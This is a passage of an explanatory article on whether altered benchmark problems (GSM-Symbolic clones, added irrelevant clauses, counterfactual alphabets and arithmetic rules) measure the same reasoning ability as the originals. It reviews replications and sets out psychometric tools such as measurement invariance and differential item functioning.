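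Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, which is easier to interpret. Phi-2's is 0.23, so its odds of solving a clone are a little under a quarter of its odds of solving the original. On a template where it solves the original 60 percent of the time, it would solve about 26 percent of the clones. Its overall accuracy falls less, from 60 to 40 percent, because it solves almost every clone of some templates and almost none of others.

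Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to find out how much chance might have affected each estimate. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, took each template's original and all 50 of its clones, and refitted the statistical model. They repeated this 2,000 times. If nearly all the estimates of β₁ fall on the same side of zero, the gap is significant. They drew whole templates rather than single problems because an AI model that gets one clone wrong will often get the others wrong too, so 50 clones of one template aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence.

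At the 5 percent threshold, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the clones. With 20 tests, about one would be significant by chance even if no model had a real gap. Długosz and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold to make even one false positive among the 20 tests unlikely. Only Phi-2's gap remained significant. They conclude that the statistical evidence for the original study's claims is weak.

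That is a fair criticism of a claim about all language models, but a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Llama3-8b-instruct lost 7.1 points and Mathstral-7b lost 6.9, yet only Mathstral's loss was significant. For Phi-3-medium, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.56, so the data are compatible with clones that are much harder than the originals and with clones that are somewhat easier. Showing that a gap is negligible requires an equivalence test and a more precise baseline than 100 originals can give.

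In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the clones, and the median gap was 5.8 points, almost the same as in the first study. This is good evidence that the 100 originals are easier for small models than their clones. But the 19 results aren't independent, because every model answered the same originals and would benefit if those problems happened to have unusually convenient numbers. The agreement therefore doesn't show whether the originals are easier because the models had seen them before or because the arithmetic is simpler.

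### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues had seen only the one printed template when they wrote their post. Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set by extracting every whole number written in digits from the originals and the clones and comparing the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The difference was highly significant. The test statistic was 0.12, which means that at the point where the distributions differ most, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points lower among the clones.

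Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened the ranges of numbers slightly to get enough clones from each template, and that the clones have more three-digit answers and fewer one-digit and two-digit ones. They argue that this hardly matters, because Gemma2-9b and Phi-3-medium add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also found that 98.9 percent of the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3 percent on the clones.

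Small differences in accuracy per calculation add up over a solution. If a typical solution has four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, 98.9 percent accuracy per calculation gives 95.7 percent per problem, and 98.3 percent gives 93.4 percent. On this rough estimate, arithmetic explains only about 2 of the 7.9 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost, though that model is one of the better ones in the study.

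To measure the effect of number size in each model, Długosz and colleagues gave every problem a score for what they call its digit load:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10}(n)$$

The sum covers the whole numbers in the text, so each extra digit adds about 1. Sophie's original problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores 5.1. One of its clones, in which Valeria has 238 toys, including 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, scores 7.4.

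They added this score to the mixed model for the eight language models with significant gaps, and it significantly predicted errors in four of the eight. Phi-3.5-mini's odds of success fell by about a quarter for each extra digit, so its odds would be roughly half as high with the numbers in Valeria's problem as with those in Sophie's. The next table shows how adding the score affected the gaps.

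| Model | Originals | Clones | Odds ratio for clones | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7b | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama3-8b | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
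| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Number size explains a good part of the gap only for Phi-3.5-mini (about half, measured on the log scale) and Mistral (about two-fifths). It explains none of the gap for Gemma2-9b, Mathstral and Llama3-8b. For Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it, accounting for number size barely changed the odds ratio, and the gaps lost significance mainly because they had been close to the threshold. Długosz and colleagues' statement that number size accounts for significance in half of the cases is therefore literally true, but it makes the effect look bigger than it is.

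However, the score ignores fractions, decimals, numbers written as words and the operations the solver has to carry out. The products 40 × 20 and 47 × 23 have nearly the same digit load, but the second is much harder for a person to compute. A better measure of arithmetic difficulty might explain more of the gap.

Some mistakes are hard to classify as either arithmetic or reasoning errors. On Valeria's problem, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 made an arithmetic error, adding 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained a mistake. On another clone, Phi-2 had to work out the price of a six-hour car hire and kept doubling the hourly rate until its answer broke off at the forty-sixth hour.

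### Letting the computer do the sums

If larger numbers are the problem, a calculator should close the gap. Długosz and colleagues tested this by rewriting the eight worked examples that come before each problem in four ways. Two versions kept the examples in ordinary language, either lightly reworded or set out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In the other two, each example was a short Python program, and the language model had to write one too. The computer ran the program, so the model had to choose the right operations but not carry them out.

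They ran these prompts only on the eight models with significant gaps. Averaging their scores gives the following picture:

| Worked examples | Originals | Clones | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.9% | 45.6% | 9.2 |
| Reworded | 43.8% | 39.7% | 4.0 |
| Under headings | 47.8% | 44.5% | 3.2 |
| Python program | 54.6% | 55.1% | −0.4 |
| Python program with headings | 56.3% | 54.9% | 1.3 |

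With programs, accuracy on the clones rose by about 9 points and accuracy on the originals hardly changed. The most striking case is Phi-2, whose accuracy on the clones rose from 39.7 to 66.6 percent, slightly above its 63.0 percent on the originals. So it could find the right operations for many of the clones it had previously got wrong, which would be unlikely if it had only memorised solutions. Part of the improvement may have another cause, though, because Phi-2 often gave no answer with the standard examples.

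The shrinking gaps still call for some caution, because Długosz and colleagues chose these eight models for their large gaps. Some of the gaps were probably large partly because the models were lucky on the 100 originals, and such luck tends to fade when conditions change. Luck can't explain the gains on the clones, since it has little effect on an average over 5,000 problems, but it may explain why the originals didn't improve as well. Memory may also explain this, if the model had stored a worded solution that didn't help it write a program. Running the other 12 models with programs would have helped to settle this.

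With the reworded examples in ordinary language, Llama3-8b's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55 to 21 percent, and it left many answers empty. Its gap between the originals and the variants was no longer significant, but a model that fails four problems in five can't show much of a gap. This weakens the finding that five of the eight models had no significant gap with any of the four new prompts.

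Długosz and colleagues hypothesize that Phi-2's gap comes from weak arithmetic, Gemma-2b's from trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, and those of Gemma2-9b and Mathstral from patterns learned in training. Some of these hypotheses have very little evidence behind them. Gemma-2b's gap disappeared with the headings, but mainly because the model solved fewer originals, 12 compared with 19 with the standard examples and 21 with the reworded ones.

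### Stronger models

All the models in the rerun have fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small even for 2024. The only evidence on stronger models from that time is the original table, where GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview lost 3.3 each, and o1-mini gained 1.5. By the 51st-test calculation, each of these changes could easily be luck. Newer models have also lost little on GSM-Symbolic. The average loss was 2.4 points in tests by Singh and colleagues, which included GPT-5.1.

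A small drop in accuracy from the originals to the clones is hard to interpret when a model scores near the top of the scale. Models that make few arithmetic mistakes would lose little accuracy on clones with larger numbers, but a model that solves 95 percent of the originals would also lose little if the clones were moderately harder in some other way. None of the three teams tested models on clones whose numbers stay within the range of the originals. If a model still did worse on those than on the originals, larger numbers could not be the reason.

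## In what ways does a variant turn into a different problem?

A clone with larger numbers needs harder arithmetic, but the solution steps stay the same. Other changes can turn a variant into a different problem by making it ambiguous, requiring a skill that the original didn't, allowing a wrong method to reach the right answer, or changing the solution steps.

### An added clause that might matter

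To make GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

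GPT-4o solved 94.9 percent of the ordinary clones and 63.1 percent of those with an added clause. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 92.7 to 77.4 percent, and Gemma2-9b-it from 79.1 to 22.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding what they mean.

People who write word problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a solver may reasonably assume that an added clause matters. How reasonable this is depends on the clause. Saying that some kiwis are small doesn't change how many kiwis there are. But another problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, the difference in what the buyer pays. Both o1 models calculated the difference for the food left after the donation, which is $39. The word "if" suggests that the donation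 matters, and some people would probably do the same.

Before each question, Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed the models eight worked examples from other GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that did not use the extra clause. Llama3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This counts against the objection, at least for small models, because a solver should have realised after eight such examples that the clauses could be ignored.

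In March 2026, an independent replication tested whether ambiguity could explain the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replicators used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new clause, meant to be irrelevant, for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. On the 945 usable questions, the drop was about as large as in the original study. The replicators then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify every clause and kept only the 117 questions whose clauses it classified as irrelevant. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which chance could explain.

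The audit accepted a clause about a discount on large orders, in a problem about a smaller order. It rejected a clause in which three of Qasim's baskets in a basketball game turned out to be worth two points instead of three. That change plausibly affects his total, so a model that used it may have been right and the answer key wrong. However, the audit also rejected a clause giving last month's sale price, which most readers would surely ignore.

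There are good reasons to doubt the audit:

- **The auditors disagreed.** Claude Opus also judged the clauses, and it kept 36 percent where GPT-5.5 kept 12. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.32. This is less damaging than it looks. Two judges who keep such different shares can't reach a kappa above about 0.39. If the figure refers to the decision to keep or drop a clause, Opus kept about nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, and the two differed mainly in strictness. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection.
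- **The original questions are missing.** A similar drop on new questions doesn't show that the old ones were equally ambiguous.
- **The filter may select what models find easy.** If GPT-5.5 thinks that small kiwis might not count, it will reject the kiwi problem, and the tested models may subtract the small kiwis for the same reason. The filter would then remove exactly the questions on which the models fail.

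With 117 questions, a real loss of three or four points could also go unnoticed. Still, the replication makes it hard to treat GPT-4o's 63 percent as a measure of reasoning, since the same model handled plainly irrelevant clauses. The replication doesn't show that the model's other mistakes were reasonable. Neither study gave the questions to people, the most direct way to find out how ambiguous they are.

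### A new rule that requires another skill

Researchers disagree about whether a puzzle with new rules still tests the same ability, and they have argued longest about letter-string analogies. In a typical one, abcd becomes abce, and the solver must say what ijkl becomes. Most people answer ijkm. In 2023, three psychologists reported that GPT-3 solved most types of these puzzles better than 57 undergraduates did on average.

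In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3's training data contained similar puzzles. They told it to use a fictional alphabet, which began x y l k w b and later ran t n j r q a, and changed the rule from moving one letter forward to moving two. If x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r becomes t n j a, because b is two places after k, and a is two places after r. GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six types of puzzle. It did about as well as before on the other two, in which the solver removes a repeated letter or puts the given letters in order and so never has to find a new one.

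The original study's first author expected the altered puzzles to be much harder for people too, so Hodel and West gave them to 121 students. The students did about as well on them as on the ordinary puzzles.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) altered the alphabet used in analogy puzzles by moving 2 to 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people solved 75 percent across all the alphabets, GPT-3 solved 49 percent and GPT-4 solved 45 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones. To check that the models had understood the new order, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came before or after another, and GPT-4 answered at least 97 percent correctly.

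Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered puzzles require counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. In their view, language models are bad at counting. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It usually wrote a program to look up the positions, without being told to. In one puzzle, q a h v becomes q a h m. The program gave the positions as 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, so GPT-4 could identify that the last letter moves two places.

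With programs, GPT-4 did about as well as people, but it did much worse without them. Its remaining errors also fit the explanation. Of the ten puzzles that involved continuing a sequence with a step of two, it solved only the one in which it used a program to measure the step.

The comparison doesn't isolate counting, though, because the two versions of GPT-4 had different instructions. The one without programs had to give only its answer, while the one with programs could reason at length first, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning.

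Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim about counting. To solve such a puzzle, it is enough to know which letter comes next, without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and GPT-4 could identify the next letter. Their stronger evidence comes from a puzzle in which the solver completes a pattern in a grid of digits. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random place, people's accuracy rose slightly, from 72 to 77 percent, while GPT-4's fell from 81 to 48. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, and it is hard to see how counting letters would explain this drop.

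Lewis and Mitchell are probably right that people don't count their way through the alphabet, but a model may solve the puzzle differently from a person. The disagreement is mostly about what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well a solver sees an analogy, the lower score understates the model's ability, because trouble finding one's place in an unfamiliar list is irrelevant to that skill. The lower score is fair if the test is meant to show whether a model can do what most people can do with the same puzzle.

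The puzzles also allow more than one sensible answer. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the solver may have sorted the letters into the new order or swapped the second and fourth. Webb and colleagues found that 46 percent of the errors GPT-4 made when using programs followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

Some newer models solve nearly all puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles each in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99 percent of those with a step of one and 97 percent of those with a step of two. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 solved 59 and 30 percent. The wider step was also hard for people, who solved 51.5 percent of such puzzles in the experiment by Webb and colleagues. The high scores of newer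 models may partly reflect training, because all the puzzles use one shuffled alphabet and similar puzzles have been public for years. If the models were trained on them, solving the altered version no longer rules out memory.

### Changing the rules of arithmetic, code and games

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks. For each task, they also wrote an easier question to check that the model understood the new rule.

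| Task | Altered rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | The numbers are in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
| Work out what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | Look up an item in a list |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | Say where these pieces start |
| Complete a group of three cards in the game SET | The numbers of shapes must be neither all the same nor all different | Say whether three cards are a valid group |

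In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 is 63. The units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. The check is to give the number that comes after 18, which is 20.

All four models consistently did worse with the altered rules, including the strongest, an early GPT-4. GPT-4 usually passed the checks, so misunderstood instructions can't explain most of its losses. But the checks don't show that the altered task is as easy as the original, because a solver can know that 20 comes after 18 in base 9 and still make mistakes when adding.

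Wu and colleagues tried to make their variants as difficult as the original problems, but they concede that this isn't always possible and that there may be no objective way to measure difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit to track, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. A musician who has to find a note of a familiar tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

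Wu and colleagues' best evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation is that the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, so the models should have done better in them if distance from base 10 were the only difficulty. Familiarity evidently helped, as it would help people, since most adults know 7 + 5 by heart in base 10 but would have to work it out in base 9. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better with the usual rules mostly did better with the altered ones, and they conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist.

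A new rule can also conflict with a habit. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests models on sums that follow altered rules. In some, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that + might mean multiplication. In others, arbitrary letters replace the symbols, so that 5 + 4 becomes 5 A 4. After eight examples, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 72B solved 29 percent of the sums with swapped symbols and 96 percent of those with letters. So it could easily learn what a new symbol meant, but it had trouble ignoring what an old one used to mean. A variant with swapped symbols therefore measures both reasoning and the ability to suppress a habit, which the original problem doesn't require.

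### A wrong method that gives the right answer

Some MatheMagic items have the opposite fault, because a solver who ignores the new rule still gets them right. If + means multiplication, 2 + 2 is still 4. In the benchmark, 400 of the 2,025 items have the same answer under the altered rule as under ordinary arithmetic.

The effect is clearest when a model sees neither the rule nor any examples, and so cannot know what has changed. Most of the models still scored close to 20 percent, because they did ordinary arithmetic, which gives the right answer on those 400 items. When O'Brien and colleagues removed them, no model scored above 0.4 percent.

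The problem shrinks as models learn the rules, but it doesn't disappear. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B solved 51.3 percent of all the items and 44.1 percent of those that weren't coincidental, so it must have solved about 80 percent of the 400 coincidental ones. When the model saw a description of the rule instead of examples, it scored 81.7 percent with or without the coincidental items.

The share of coincidences also depends on the rule. It is zero for changing the sign of the answer and 65 percent for rotating the digits of each number, because rotating 52 by two places gives 52. Qwen2.5 72B scored about the same on the rotation items however many examples it saw, which suggests that it was doing ordinary arithmetic throughout. When O'Brien and colleagues told it the rule, its score fell. They suggest that a model that knows about a new rule may expect the answer to change and force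 a change where none is needed, which would mean that the score fell when the model started trying to do the task properly.

O'Brien and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the coincidental items:

1. The altered rule still applies to them, and the answer just happens to be the same.
2. Removing them would change the mix of rules, since some rules produce many more coincidences than others.
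3. Without them, models might learn that the ordinary answer is never correct.

The third reason supports keeping such items among the worked examples, but it doesn't require counting them in the score. The second matters less if researchers report each rule separately. As for the first, a correct item can still fail to distinguish a solver who follows the rule from one who ignores it.

Variants that keep the original answer, such as Tendai's limes or the new stories by Singh and colleagues, have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises the calculation can give the memorised answer without working it out.

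Items with too few examples cause the reverse error, in which a sound method gets no credit. If the only example is 2 + 3 = 10, the rule could be to add 5 to the sum or to double it. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model turn each wrong answer's explanation into a program and check whether the program fitted all the examples. With one example, counting the answers that passed as correct raised GPT-5's accuracy by as much as 59 points. With 16 or more examples, it made almost no difference.

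### New values that change the solution

A template normally changes the numbers and keeps the solution, but some values need a different solution. One GSM-Symbolic problem concerns a phone booth where a call costs $0.60 a minute, and the price drops to $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes. The question is how much a 60-minute call costs. The natural formula for a call of *t* minutes is

$$10 \times 0.60 + (t - 10) \times 0.50$$

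This gives $6 + $25 = $31. These are some new values that a careless template might produce:

| Change | Correct solution | Answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (60 minutes) | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31.00 | The solver needs both prices |
| A 20-minute call | 10 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.50 | $11.00 | Averaging the two prices also works |
| An 8-minute call | 8 × 0.60 | $4.80 | The second price is irrelevant |
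| The price "drops" to $0.70 | None | None | The problem contradicts itself |

Half of the 20-minute call is charged at each price, so a solver can take a shortcut and multiply 20 by the average price of $0.55. A solver who wrongly believes that averaging always works also gets the correct answer, $11, but would get the wrong answer, $33, for the 60-minute call. If the 20-minute call had been the original and the 60-minute call the variant, the new number would have removed the shortcut and exposed the mistake.

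The 8-minute call removes a step, so the problem is easier for anyone who reads it carefully. But the second price is now a distraction, like the small kiwis, and a solver who applies the usual steps will calculate 10 × 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = $5.00. If the template's writer entered only the formula above, the answer key will contain the same error, and a model that reasoned correctly will be marked wrong.

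Adding clauses to a problem creates more ways for new numbers to change the steps needed to solve it. In a harder version by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and any bill over $10 gets a 25 percent discount. A 60-minute call now costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. A 15-minute call costs $8.50, and neither the third price nor the discount applies. Two clones of this template can therefore differ by several steps even when only one number in the text changes.

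Template writers can attach conditions to prevent this, but only for the cases they think of. The writer of the phone template, for example, could require every call to last longer than 25 minutes. Few writers would have foreseen the trouble with the cancelling terms in the Putnam problem about the buoy.

A second reply is that a good solver should cope with the 8-minute call, because noticing when the usual steps no longer apply is part of reasoning. That is true, and it may make the call a good test item. But the item then tests something that the 60-minute call doesn't, so the two are no longer clones.

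### Which way the scores move

The four kinds of change don't all move scores in the same direction, and checking the answer key catches few of them. In the table, checking the answer key means confirming the answer under the writer's own reading of the problem.

| Change | Effect on scores for the variants | Does checking the answer key catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous clause | Too low | No, because the answer is right as the writer meant the question |
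| Rule that requires another skill | Too low, if the skill is not part of the construct | No, because the answer is correct |
| Coincidentally correct answer | Too high | No, unless the check also compares it with the answer from the old method |
| Values that change the solution | Either | Only if the values make the key wrong or the problem impossible, and the checker doesn't reuse the template's formula |

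Because the errors have opposite signs, they can offset one another. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the originals but can follow an unfamiliar rule on only 70 percent of the variants, and falls back on the old rule whenever it fails. If a fifth of the variants happen to have the same answer under both rules, the model gains 6 points and scores 76 percent. The variant gap is then 4 points instead of 10, even though the answer key is correct.

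## How can one test whether originals and variants measure one ability?

Two sets of problems can be equally difficult on average without measuring the same ability. Suppose models A, B and C solve 80, 70 and 60 percent of the originals, and 60, 70 and 80 percent of the variants. Both sets average 70 percent, but they rank the models in opposite orders, so success on the originals depends on something different from success on the variants.

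Reversals found in practice are milder. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, then reworded the statements and asked again. One kind of rewording only turned a comparison around, so that √x ≥ 0 became 0 ≤ √x. OpenAI's GPT-4o got none of these wrong, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7 percent wrong. When the rewording instead replaced a term with its definition, so that a prime became a number with exactly two positive divisors, GPT-4o got 10 percent wrong and Sonnet 6 percent. Some of these sets had only about two dozen questions, so a few answers can produce such differences, and a researcher needs a way to tell a real reversal from chance.

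### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that equally able solvers have the same chance on an item, whichever version they receive. In symbols, with θ for ability, the requirement is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{version}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta)$$

*Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with tests made for humans, gives the general definition, which the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. It also describes a weaker form, metric invariance, in which an item is tied equally closely to the ability in both groups but can be easier for one of them. Under metric invariance, an original and its variant have the same discrimination but can differ in difficulty.

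In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of a solver's odds of success on an item is a(θ − b), where θ is the solver's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If a variant is harder than its original by d but has the same discrimination, the log-odds fall by a × d. Every solver's odds therefore shrink by the same factor, regardless of ability.

| What the two versions share | Gap between them | Expected ranking of models |
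|---|---|---|
| Ability, discrimination and difficulty | None, for any model | The same |
| Ability and discrimination | The same change in log-odds for every model | The same |
| Ability only | Depends on the model's ability, and can change sign | The same |
| Not even the ability | Differs between equally able models | Can change |

With a = 1 and d = 0.5, for example, every model's odds of success shrink to 61 percent of what they were. A model that solves 95 percent of such originals should solve 92 percent of the variants. If it solves only 80 percent, its odds have fallen from 19 to 4, much more than a general increase in difficulty can explain. The extra drop must come from something specific to this model, such as a skill it lacks or its memory of the originals.

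The last column of the table holds because, if one ability governs both versions and more of it always helps, the more able model has the higher expected score on both, even if the variants are harder or less discriminating. So if two models swap order by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of a second ability or of memory. A gap between scores on the two versions that doesn't change the order is compatible with ordinary drift.

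### Differential item functioning, step by step

An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) checks invariance one item at a time. For example, 200 children and 200 chatbots might answer a long test that includes the version of Maya's problem in which 6 of the 18 pencils she gives away are red. A researcher can use the following method to test whether the red pencils affect the two groups differently.

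1. Score every solver on the rest of the test, leaving out the item under study. This score stands in for ability.
2. Sort the solvers into bands with similar scores.
3. In each band, divide the children's odds of solving the item by the chatbots' odds.
4. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio. The usual method, by Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, gives more weight to bands with more solvers in both groups.
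5. Check whether the ratio is large enough to matter and too far from 1 to be luck.

| Score on the rest of the test | Children who solve the item | Chatbots who solve it | Children's odds | Chatbots' odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 100 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Middle | 60 of 80 (75%) | 32 of 64 (50%) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| High | 18 of 20 (90%) | 93 of 124 (75%) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
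| Everyone | 128 of 200 (64%) | 128 of 200 (64%) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

Both groups solve the item 64 percent of the time, so a comparison of raw scores would show no difference. But most of the chatbots do well on the rest of the test, and at every level they do worse on this item than children at the same level. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, calls an odds ratio below 1.5 negligible and one of 2 or more large, whichever group the item favours, so a ratio of 3 counts as large.

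The researcher would then repeat the steps for the original problem, which doesn't mention red pencils. If the odds ratio there is close to 1, the added clause explains the difference between the groups, and it adds more difficulty for chatbots than for children, whether or not it also makes the problem harder for children.

In this example the ratio is the same in every band, which testing specialists call uniform DIF. It corresponds to a difference in difficulty. The ratio can also change with ability, in which case the item's discrimination differs between the groups. Logistic regression can detect both. It predicts the log-odds of success from the rest score R, the group G (0 for children, 1 for chatbots) and their product:

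$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (R \times G)$$

If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ differs from zero, the group difference grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

### People and chatbots on the same exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues did this with two tests in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, from the 2026 Educational Data Mining conference. One was a 22-question multiple-choice chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students, and the other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. The researchers gave each test as a PDF to six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each chatbot 20 times, which produced 120 sets of answers.

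Logistic regression flagged 10 of 22 chemistry questions and 10 of 40 entrance-exam questions. In chemistry, chatbots did better than equally able students on four of the ten flagged questions and worse on six. One question that favoured chatbots requires following a solution's concentration through several steps. Chatbots answered it correctly 92 percent of the time and students 43 percent. Another requires seeing that gas volumes "measured under the same conditions" can stand in for amounts of gas. Students got this right 78 percent of the time and chatbots 37 percent. Two chemistry experts who studied the flagged questions thought that chatbots did well where a fixed rule settles the answer, and badly on diagrams, implied meanings and long calculations. They didn't look at the unflagged questions, which may have many of the same features.

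The researchers also checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeating the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged three questions in more than 10 percent of the runs, one of which was among the ten. Success on these three questions was only weakly related to success on the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend leaving such questions out.

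They distrust the Mantel–Haenszel method, which flagged many more questions than the regression and contradicted it about who had the advantage. But the contradiction looks like a mistake. Both methods flagged 20 of the same questions, and they disagree on the direction for all 20. In chemistry, the raw scores agree with the regression, so someone probably reversed a sign in the Mantel–Haenszel results.

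A more serious weakness is that the 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots. Twenty runs of one chatbot resemble one student sitting the same test twenty times, so the results look more certain than they are. The check with random students can't reveal this problem because those students were all different people. The study therefore shows that these six chatbots have a different profile from students, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots in general.

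### Prompts and languages as groups

The groups in a DIF analysis can also be versions of the test, which is closer to the case of originals and variants. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, treats each way of writing a prompt as a group. The data come from *DOVE*, in which Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected models' answers to benchmark questions under thousands of combinations of instruction wording, answer labels and separating characters. The dissertation covers five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 6,005 of these combinations.

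Ordinary DIF methods compare a few groups, but here there are thousands. A prompt can also change both the difficulty of the task and how well the model works, whereas a person's nationality doesn't change the exam paper. The dissertation's statistical model, PrismEval, splits the variation in scores into an effect for each feature of the prompt and a leftover effect for each task. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive to it than others. Only a small set of tasks became harder or easier beyond what the general effects explained, and the dissertation attributes those shifts to ambiguity in the tasks.

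Translation changes a problem more thoroughly, but the numbers and steps stay the same, so each translation is a variant. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 small and mid-sized models on 250 grade-school maths problems in English and ten other languages. Models may be weaker in Swahili in general, and a simple comparison would then make every Swahili problem look faulty. To avoid this, they used the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchor items to put English and the other language on one scale. They then measured how far each remaining problem departed from that scale.

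On average, 48.3 percent of the remaining problems shifted significantly in difficulty, ranging from 34 percent in some languages to 63 percent in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 units, enough to lower a 50 percent chance of success to 24 percent. The percentages of shifted problems are probably somewhat too high, because the significance test treats the 102 models as independent when many share an ancestor. Translated exam questions also shift in difficulty for people, because unfamiliar phrasing or settings make some of them harder.

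The order of difficulty carried over only partly. Agreement across the eleven languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Metric invariance allows difficulties to differ but requires equal discriminations, which were the less stable of the two. Noise from having few models doesn't fully explain this, since Dhar and colleagues got similar estimates within each language when they split the models in half.

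### Changes that people would hardly notice

Test makers chose their incidentals with people in mind, and the evidence suggests that some of these features are radicals for models.

The clearest cases come from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which made 15 kinds of small change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Putting quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around a question lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by 6.4 percentage points on average and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by 3.7 points. It made no difference to GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody tested these versions on people, but extra punctuation or spacing around a question is very unlikely to change a student's answer. Typos and stray spaces inside words lowered all eight models' scores by 1.6 to 5.5 points, but typos slow human readers too.

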